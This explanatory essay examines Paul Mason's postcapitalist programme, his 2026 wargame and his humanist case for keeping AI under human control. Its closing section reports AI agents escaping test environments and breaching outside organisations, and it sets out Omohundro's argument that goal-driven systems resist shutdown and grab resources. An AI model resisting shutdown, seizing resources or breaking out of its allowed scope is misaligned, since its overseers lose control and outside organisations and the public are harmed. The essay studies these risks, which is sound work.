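- The government would break up the technology monopolies or take them into social ownership, and take over the carbon industries to force down emissions.
- It would socialise the financial sector, while leaving some room for finance to allocate capital.
- It would provide utilities publicly and support co-operatives and mutual banks.
- It would become a "wiki-state" that nurtures peer production, the unpaid collaboration behind projects like Wikipedia.

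Mason keeps the market during the transition because he expects competition to turn the falling cost of information goods into lower prices. His working model in 2019 was Barcelona under its mayor Ada Colau, a former housing activist who lost office in 2023. Mason reported that the city had assigned 22 staff and €16 million over four years to the co-operative economy, and had more than 4,800 registered co-operatives. It also used its procurement budget of €1 billion a year to make contractors treat data as a public good. The direct support, at €4 million a year, was equal to 0.4% of the procurement budget. The number of co-operatives doesn't show how many the policy created.

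Other left-wing writers of the period wanted similar things. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams demanded full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and an end to the work ethic. They gave more thought than Mason to how the left might win, and wanted it to build think tanks, media and organisations over decades, as the neoliberals had. Aaron Bastani, in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), preferred free public services to cash, and extended the promise of abundance from information to solar power, minerals from asteroids and laboratory-grown meat. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by the AI company Anthropic, also lists a basic income among possible ways to share the gains, beside sovereign wealth funds and schemes that give people equity. Mason still differs from Anthropic in that he would take away the information owners' property rights as well as taxing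 their income.

Lucas's main political objection is that the programme depends on unspecified "governments". These governments would have to suppress finance, take charge of the oil companies and break up the technology firms, but every ruling party in the developed world was committed to supporting private finance. Mason himself wrote that Greece's Syriza government, which wanted far less, met resistance "as white blood cells attack a virus". Lucas considers the networked individuals who are supposed to drive the change to be at most "a placeholder for an answer". This seems right as a reading of the 2015 book, because using networks does not give people a common interest in socialising the banks.

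### Why not a central plan?

Mason rejects the obvious alternative, state planning of the economy. His favourite socialist utopia is *Red Star*, a novel by Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik rival of Lenin. Bogdanov's Martians have so much that they need no wages. Public tables show which industries are short of labour, and people volunteer to fill the gaps. Mason also took from Bogdanov the lesson that socialists should not seize power in a backward country. In the Soviet Union, Stalin forced up growth by moving resources into industry, without the rising productivity that could have led to abundance.

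Mason accepts much of the free-market case against planning. In the 1920s the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not calculate without market prices. A planner choosing between steel and concrete for a bridge, for example, has to know what else people could do with each material. Prices carry that information because rival users bid for the materials. Without a market, Mises wrote, "there is only groping in the dark". Hayek conceded that a state with enough information and computing power might in principle do the calculation, and some people have revived the idea now that data centres are so large. Mason thinks a modern society is too complex for a single plan, and that much peer production goes unmeasured.

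His alternative is to simulate policies first, try things on a small scale and expand what works. In 2015 he proposed using agent-based models for the simulations. In such a model, simulated households and firms each follow their own rules, and their interactions determine what happens to the economy as a whole. A government could use one to look for side effects of a basic income before paying it to anyone.

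### The 2026 wargame

The simulation that Mason reported in November 2026 is much simpler. It has five players, which he calls factions:

- the British state
- "legacy capital", such as Tesco, Serco and the high-street banks
- the workers
- the American AI giants
- China, which wants to flood Europe with cheap goods and open-source AI

The game runs over six electoral cycles to 2060. The factions' tactics range from cautious coexistence to drastic moves such as a ban on corporate ownership of AI, a ban on Chinese software or a mass strike against AI while unions still have power. The factions remember what failed and can bear grudges. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40% of the electorate, the state has to ally with existing companies against the American giants, or with the giants against existing companies, to avoid fiscal collapse.

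Mason played the game slowly with human players and also ran it tens of thousands of times as a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with randomly varied inputs to show the range of results. He could not get a stable capitalism by 2060, "no matter how hard" he changed the starting values. In almost all cases where the state stayed democratic, it sided with domestic business and the workers. Britain then had to accept second-rate AI and companies less productive than their American rivals. In "a large number of instances" it became postcapitalist.

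The winning coalition partly answers Lucas, but Mason's answer has changed since 2015. The state is now the pivotal player, and the networked individual is not among the factions.

Mason introduced the game with forecasts from the OBR and Anthropic, and he got some of them wrong.

| Forecast | Mason's version | The source |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on British productivity, highest estimate | 0.8% over ten years | 0.8 percentage points a year, or about 8% over ten years |
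| Wages fall from 40% to 20% of British GDP by 2075 | Tax receipts crater and mass unemployment follows | Tax falls from 38% to just under 35% of GDP, with total GDP unchanged |
| Extreme scenario for the United States in 2030 | 15% growth and 11% unemployment | 15.4% growth and 11.9% unemployment |

The error about tax matters most, because Mason justifies the forced alliance by saying that a collapsing wage share leaves only corporation tax to fund the state. The OBR assumes an average tax rate of 46% on wages and 27% on profits, so moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits costs the government 20 × (0.46 − 0.27) = 3.8% of GDP. That is a serious loss, but the remaining wages would still yield about 9% of GDP, and VAT roughly another 7%. The OBR calls the scenario "highly stylised" and warns that AI profits may end up offshore, where Britain would struggle to tax them. Something like that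 would have to happen on a large scale to cause the fiscal collapse Mason describes.

The Anthropic scenarios, to which Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities, give him better support on distribution. In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI. Office and professional workers lose heavily, workers in other occupations gain, and the whole increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Compensating the losers would take unprecedented transfers of about 9% of GDP. The model leaves out politics, as Mason complains. But it also assumes competitive markets, so it cannot produce the monopoly rents that he says will flow to America in all of Anthropic's success scenarios. It also stops at 2030, largely because it excludes advances in robotics, while Mason's game continues for another thirty years.

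The wargame's rules and code do not appear to be public, and running it many times cannot make up for that. In an invented game, for example, capitalism might count as stable if wages are still above 15% of GDP after six electoral cycles. If the rules cut the wage share by a quarter each cycle, a starting share of 40% ends at about 7%, and even one of 80% ends at 14%, so every run fails, however many there are. If the rules cut it by a tenth instead, every starting share from 30% upwards passes. Varying the starting values tests how much they matter under a given set of rules, but those rules may determine the outcome whatever the starting values are.

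Korinek and colleagues show how much one such assumption can change the results. In their extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. When wages can adjust freely, the figure drops to 2.6%, but those workers' pay ends up 42% below what it would have been without AI, instead of 11.5% below. Readers can see this because the paper includes the equations and an online tool lets anyone change the settings. Mason could publish his rules too and let people who disagree rewrite them. He could also start the game in 1980, with the technology and union strength of the time, and see whether it wrongly shows capitalism ending before 2015.

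## Why does Mason want AI kept under human control, and how would he secure it?

Mason wants machines to do most of the work, but he doesn't want them to decide how people live. In *Clear Bright Future* (2019) he warned of machine control, his term for letting algorithms or AI systems make decisions that people should make. He thought people might accept it because they had spent decades deferring to the market. To refuse it, they would need an argument for putting humans first.

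### From the market to the machine

Mason's argument starts with factory work. In *Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms*, an extract from the book, he says industry has spent two hundred years moving workers "to the side" of the process. Someone who minds a spinning machine watches it and steps in when a thread breaks. The machine is only partly independent, because a person set it up and can stop it. Mason thinks computers continue this pattern up to the point where machines can give themselves instructions, when humanity might step aside for good.

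To explain why anyone would allow this, Mason asks readers to imagine handing all their important decisions to a machine that thinks more logically than any person. He hopes they would scorn the idea. Then he replaces "machine" with "market". For three decades, he says, millions of people let market forces shape their behaviour and overrule their democratic rights. Mason calls this a "gateway for submission to the logic of the machine" (quoted in O'Connell, 2019, *Life after capitalism*, a review for the New Statesman).

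Mason calls the kind of person this produced the "neoliberal self". In *Paul Mason wants to Make Humanism Great Again*, an interview with the student newspaper The Beaver, he said that his father's generation knew how to negotiate collectively, but later generations learned to see themselves as bundles of assets and debts. Central banks ended each financial crisis with a rescue, so people also learned that nothing very bad ever happened. Talking to Brooks in *Popular Front 2.0*, Mason imagined a machine later this century asking on what basis people demanded the right to control it, and people with hollowed-out selves answering, "well, we see your point".

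Governments in 2026 fit this account better than the public does. Rhodes (2026) writes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that AI companies say only governments can slow them down, while the American government says the market will set the pace. But Rhodes also thinks most people don't seem to want the technology. If markets had trained people to submit to machines, one would expect more enthusiasm. The analogy between markets and machines is also loose, because a market has no goals of its own. Hayek defended markets for letting people pursue their own plans without a central authority, so someone who agrees with him has good reason to refuse an AI ruler.

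Mason also thinks controlling AI is urgent because intelligent machines will follow somebody's values. He expects those to be the values of Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping unless people bring the machines under control and give them human values.

### A theory of human nature

Mason wants AI kept under human control because he is a radical humanist. He believes that humans share a nature that grounds universal rights and justifies putting human purposes above those of machines and markets. He draws mainly on manuscripts from 1844 in which Marx called humans "species-beings", who consciously remake the world together and produce things for one another. Marx argued that capitalism alienates people from this nature because what they make belongs to someone else and becomes a power over them. For him, freedom would mean regaining control of that shared activity.

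Mason supports Marx with the work of Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes. In one of Tomasello's experiments, an adult stopped halfway through a shared game. Children under two tried to bring the adult back in, but young chimpanzees did not. According to P2P Foundation's *Radical Humanism and Anthromodernism for the 21st Century*, an admiring review of the book, Mason took from this research that language and culture evolved less to pass on knowledge than to organise collaboration. Since both keep changing, "human nature includes both biology and history", and people can change a great deal without ceasing to be human. Mason had argued in an earlier essay, *Who is Eleni Haifa?*, that technology, poorer economic prospects and greater personal freedom had changed human character during the 2000s.

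He also lists abilities he considers unique to humans: learning throughout their lives, reasoning about choices, imagining a thing before making it, using language to picture a different world, and rejecting the hierarchies they live in. Anderson, in *Paul Mason’s Socialist Humanist Manifesto*, welcomed the list but wanted more on what humans share with other animals.

AI now makes the list awkward, because language models can plan a piece of software before writing it, reason through hard mathematics and describe imaginary worlds in dozens of languages. If these abilities give someone rights, a machine that has them also has a claim to rights, and a newborn baby, who has hardly any of them, has a weak one. Mason wants the baby to have a strong claim and the machine to have none. He could base rights on the capacity to suffer, or on the relationships of care that every child needs from birth,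 which would suit his emphasis on collaboration. But then he would have to address whether a machine that could suffer would have rights, if anyone ever built one.

### Dataism, transhumanism and the academic left

Mason thinks several influential schools of thought have left people unable to answer the machine's question.

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari described "dataism", the view that organisms are algorithms and that the flow of data is the highest value. Harari treats a baboon's decision whether to grab bananas near a lion as a calculation that weighs hunger against danger. If human choices are also calculations, a computer with more data might know what people want better than they do, and it could be sensible to obey it. Harari presents dataism as a new religion that he is reporting on. He doubts free will himself, but ends the book by asking whether organisms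 really are just algorithms.

Mason answers dataism with a materialist theory of information, in which data always depends on physical things and human labour. Physics supports the claim that data depends on physical things. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must give off a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. But a dataist can agree that brains and chips are both physical. Dataism is weaker as an account of value, because a stock exchange handles far more data than a child does, yet nobody would save the exchange before the child in a fire.

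Mason also examines experiments in which brain activity begins several hundred milliseconds before people report deciding to move. These matter because if nobody ever really chooses, people lose little by handing their choices to a machine, though O'Connell wondered what the detour contributed. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues argued that the early activity may be random fluctuation drifting towards a threshold, rather than a decision the brain has already made, which helps Mason's case.

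Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and modest intelligence. Many of them consider this a continuation of humanism, since vaccines and spectacles also overcame natural limits. Some expect a singularity, a point when machines improve themselves so fast that human history changes course. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, the futurist John Smart says the world crossed the threshold of self-improving AI in February 2026. He welcomes AI as a new form of life that will help bring humanity back into balance with nature.

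As Ed O'Loughlin put it in The Irish Times, Mason sees transhumanism as a dream of the super-rich to free themselves from everyone else while keeping their money. Enhancements that only they could afford would give inequality a biological basis. But Mason can't object to people changing human nature, because he thinks they have always done so. His disagreement with the transhumanists is about who gets the benefits and who stays in charge.

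Mason is harshest on academics from his own side. The French Marxist Louis Althusser described history as "a process without a subject", meaning that social structures drive events and individuals mostly carry them out. This explains why well-meaning people so often reproduce the systems they dislike. Michel Foucault brought a similar suspicion to knowledge, studying how institutions such as prisons and clinics define what counts as normal. The posthumanist Donna Haraway argued that people are already cyborgs. As e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* puts it, humans developed alongside their tools, so there was never a pure human, untouched by technology, for machines to corrupt.

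Mason replies that another word for a process without a subject is "machine", and that a left that believes in such a process has nobody to liberate. He also thinks that human rights have no basis without some quality common to everyone. O’Connell found this frustrating because Mason treats postmodernists as recommending the condition they were describing. Mason is closer to Haraway than he suggests, since he also thinks that humans make themselves through their tools. Most far-right voters have never read Foucault, and Mason offers little evidence that philosophy seminars weakened resistance to the far right.

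### Surveillance in the West and in China

Companies and governments know far more about people than people know about them, and Mason thinks this gives them power over behaviour. He said in Huck's *Paul Mason on robots, revolt and why capitalism is fucked* that people have no idea how much power someone gains by knowing 5,000 things about them. He also wrote that people don't have the right to know that this is going on. This was wrong for Europe by 2019, because the EU's data protection law, in force since May 2018, lets people see the data that companies hold on them and obliges companies to disclose some automated decisions. Few people use these rights, which may be closer to his real complaint.

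Mason assumed that Silicon Valley companies tried various things and found that advertising aimed at closely watched users worked, rather than plotting to control people. China was the one place where he thought an elite had planned such control. He grouped together the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang, an app that makes Communist Party members watch ideological videos, and the planned social credit system. Howard, who interviewed him again in 2019, said that system would record citizens' behaviour and use it to decide what they deserved, from loans to promotions.

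Later research supports him much more on Xinjiang than on social credit. Human Rights Watch examined a police app in 2019 and found that it flagged people in Xinjiang for ordinary behaviour such as using too much electricity. But Jeremy Daum of Yale, and Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of the research institute MERICS, found no single national score for each citizen. Social credit is a patchwork of government records and blacklists, aimed mostly at companies, and officials run much of it with little advanced technology. The best-known blacklist bars people who ignore court orders to pay their debts from buying air and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities did give residents points, and Rongcheng started everyone on 1,000, but the central government later told local authorities to stop inventing penalties that had no basis in law.

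### The far right online

Mason had once expected networks to make people freer, but by 2019 he was explaining why they had also helped the far right. He argued that governments and elites tried three responses to the revolts of 2011 to 2013: censorship, information bubbles they controlled, and floods of fake news. Only the last worked, he said, because it used the network's own power against it. Abuse then drove many people offline, leaving more of the online space to the far right. He told Howard that the voice channels of Xbox and PlayStation were full of hatred of women, and that misogyny was "the glue" of the far-right movement.

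*How to Stop Fascism* (2021) develops this into a theory. Mason defines fascism as the fear of freedom, triggered by a glimpse of freedom. He describes a set of beliefs that spreads easily online, in which migrants and feminists threaten the majority, science and the media can't be trusted, and a violent reckoning will put things right. Because these beliefs spread without a party, he thinks banning organisations won't be enough. He wants the left and the liberal centre to ally against fascism, as they did in the French and Spanish Popular Fronts of 1936.

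Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked American YouTube users in 2020 and found that most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment. YouTube seldom recommended such channels to people who weren't already following similar ones. This fits Mason's idea of communities that gather around a shared grievance, but it counts against the idea that algorithms radicalise ordinary viewers.

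Mason went much further than the evidence when he told Howard that Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had enabled Putin to rig the 2016 American election and help rig the Brexit vote. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the consultancy had not worked on the referendum beyond some early enquiries. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian accounts in 2016, with no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. Mason returned to the subject in *The frontline of our war with Putin is the phone* (2026), warning that Britain was nowhere near ready for Russian disinformation and sabotage.

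### Ethics, data rights and awkward customers

On his website's page for *Clear Bright Future*, Mason says that writing the book led him to the unexpected conclusion that ethical rules, safety standards and prudent regulation of new technology are not enough without something close to a shared moral philosophy. He still wants the regulation. In a review of the book for the Herald, Maxwell writes that Mason insists AI must never become fully autonomous, and that technology companies must build it around a "comprehensive ethical system" that protects human life.

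Mason prefers virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle and judges a life by how far people develop good character and realise their abilities within a community. He contrasts it with utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Mason told Brooks that an AI given that aim and asked how to run society would invent an aerosol that squirts morphine up everyone's nose. An Aristotelian could object that a drugged population isn't living well, even if it feels happy.

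An essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also favors virtue ethics, calling it the most promising traditional theory for artificial moral agents. But virtue ethicists disagree about which virtues are central and who exemplifies them, a point acknowledged in a 2022 discussion at the Carnegie Council. Aristotle defended slavery, so someone would have to decide which of his ideas an AI should adopt, and Mason doesn't explain who.

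Mason told Howard that people should control their own data, that non-profit companies or public utilities should replace the monopolies that hoard information, and that everyone should receive a basic income to make up for the jobs that machines take. He also suggested to Brooks that the law could limit nudging, which means designing choices to steer people towards a particular option. The EU's AI Act now does a little of this. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that manipulate people into significantly harmful decisions, along with some kinds of social scoring.

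Mason also asks people to resist in small ways in daily life. He suggests that staff and customers at the sandwich chain Pret a Manger talk as human beings instead of following a script of friendliness, and that shoppers reject automated checkouts that try to sell them a Toblerone. This is in tension with his wish to automate as much work as possible. He could reply that he objects to the sales pitch, not the machine, but a shopper who goes to a human cashier still helps to keep a job that Mason thinks need not exist.

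He expects such refusals to bring people together, as they did for the pioneers of the labour movement. But those pioneers had more leverage, because a mill could not run without its spinners. A supermarket loses very little when a few customers avoid a checkout, and the more machines do, the less workers can achieve by refusing to work. Maxwell was unimpressed by Mason's advice that networked individuals should "find each other and act".

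### What reviewers thought

Most reviewers liked the book's ambition more than its plan. Maxwell called it an "undeniably compelling account" of the dangers but thought its proposals were thin. Prospect found it "a bit baffling—but important". O'Loughlin called it "a very interesting book" but felt that Mason's need to frame everything through Marx grew tiresome, whereas O'Connell thought Mason was at his best on Marx.

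Both O'Connell and Maxwell were surprised by how little Mason wrote about climate change. O'Connell thought the subject got little more space than the 1996 play *Shopping and Fucking*. Such brief coverage is strange in a book about humanity's future, especially as Mason had written at length about energy policy in *PostCapitalism*.

The Marxist review that P2P Foundation reprints objects most strongly to Mason's replacement of the working class with the networked individual. The reviewer thinks Mason could still speak of a networked working class, and fears that the best-connected people will appoint themselves leaders of everyone else. In *Marx on AI*, Dillow (2026) similarly criticizes other writers who worry about what technology is doing to "us", arguing that capitalists decide how to use new technology and do so in their own interests. Mason agrees about the capitalists, but his appeal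 to humanity as a whole makes it harder to say who has to defeat whom.

### Would a superhuman machine care?

In Mason's imaginary conversation, people give in to a machine because they can't justify themselves. This assumes that the machine would wait for their permission, but a machine that could overpower humanity would not need to win an argument with it.

Mason drew on the AI safety researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a superhuman system could be dangerous even without malice. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. For example, a machine built only to win at chess will win fewer games if someone switches it off, and more if it has extra computers. Telling it about human dignity won't change how it acts unless its goals already include dignity.

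Mason's humanism can therefore influence only people, and mostly before anyone builds such a machine. It might persuade voters to forbid the machine, or engineers to aim for something better than profit. That influence is worth having, but it leaves open whether the engineers can succeed. Mason writes of programming machines with human values, but developers train a language model on examples and reward the answers they like, rather than writing its values line by line. What the model learns may match their wishes in training but depart from them elsewhere.

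O'Connell accused Mason of "magical thinking" for taking Omohundro and Yudkowsky at face value, and said the people closest to AI tended to be wary of grand claims about it. That was fair in 2019 but is much less so now. Bryant (2026) reports in *The Perfect Apocalypse* that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball regards such predictions as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The industry may well gain from making its products sound powerful, but the danger could still be real.

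Events in 2026 have made the technical problem harder to dismiss. Bryant writes that in July about 1,200 AI agents that should have stayed inside closed test environments hacked into another company. Rhodes mentions OpenAI agents that ignored restrictions and breached government agencies. A different owner, such as a co-operative, would have had the same trouble if it had trained the agents in the same way. Making AI obedient would not be enough either, since a dictator could do terrible things with an AI that obeyed perfectly.

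Mason's recent columns are almost entirely about ownership. In November 2026 he wrote that language models present humanity with an "all-or-nothing choice" over who owns information. A year earlier he had opened a column with news that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude for cyberattacks, but when he discussed policy he set "risk, criminality and safety" aside and turned to property rights. dw2 (2025) argues in *The Oligarch Control Problem* that the danger from the few people who will control the most powerful systems deserves as much attention as the danger from the systems themselves.

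The remedies can also conflict. Mason wants to break up the technology monopolies, and the Oxford economist Carvalho also considers competition policy a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI. With more developers, each would have less power, but more organisations would have to get the technical problem right, under more pressure to release their systems first. A single public laboratory could work more slowly and carefully, but it would put the technology in the hands of the state, and Mason's examples of Trump, Putin and Xi show why that might be worse.
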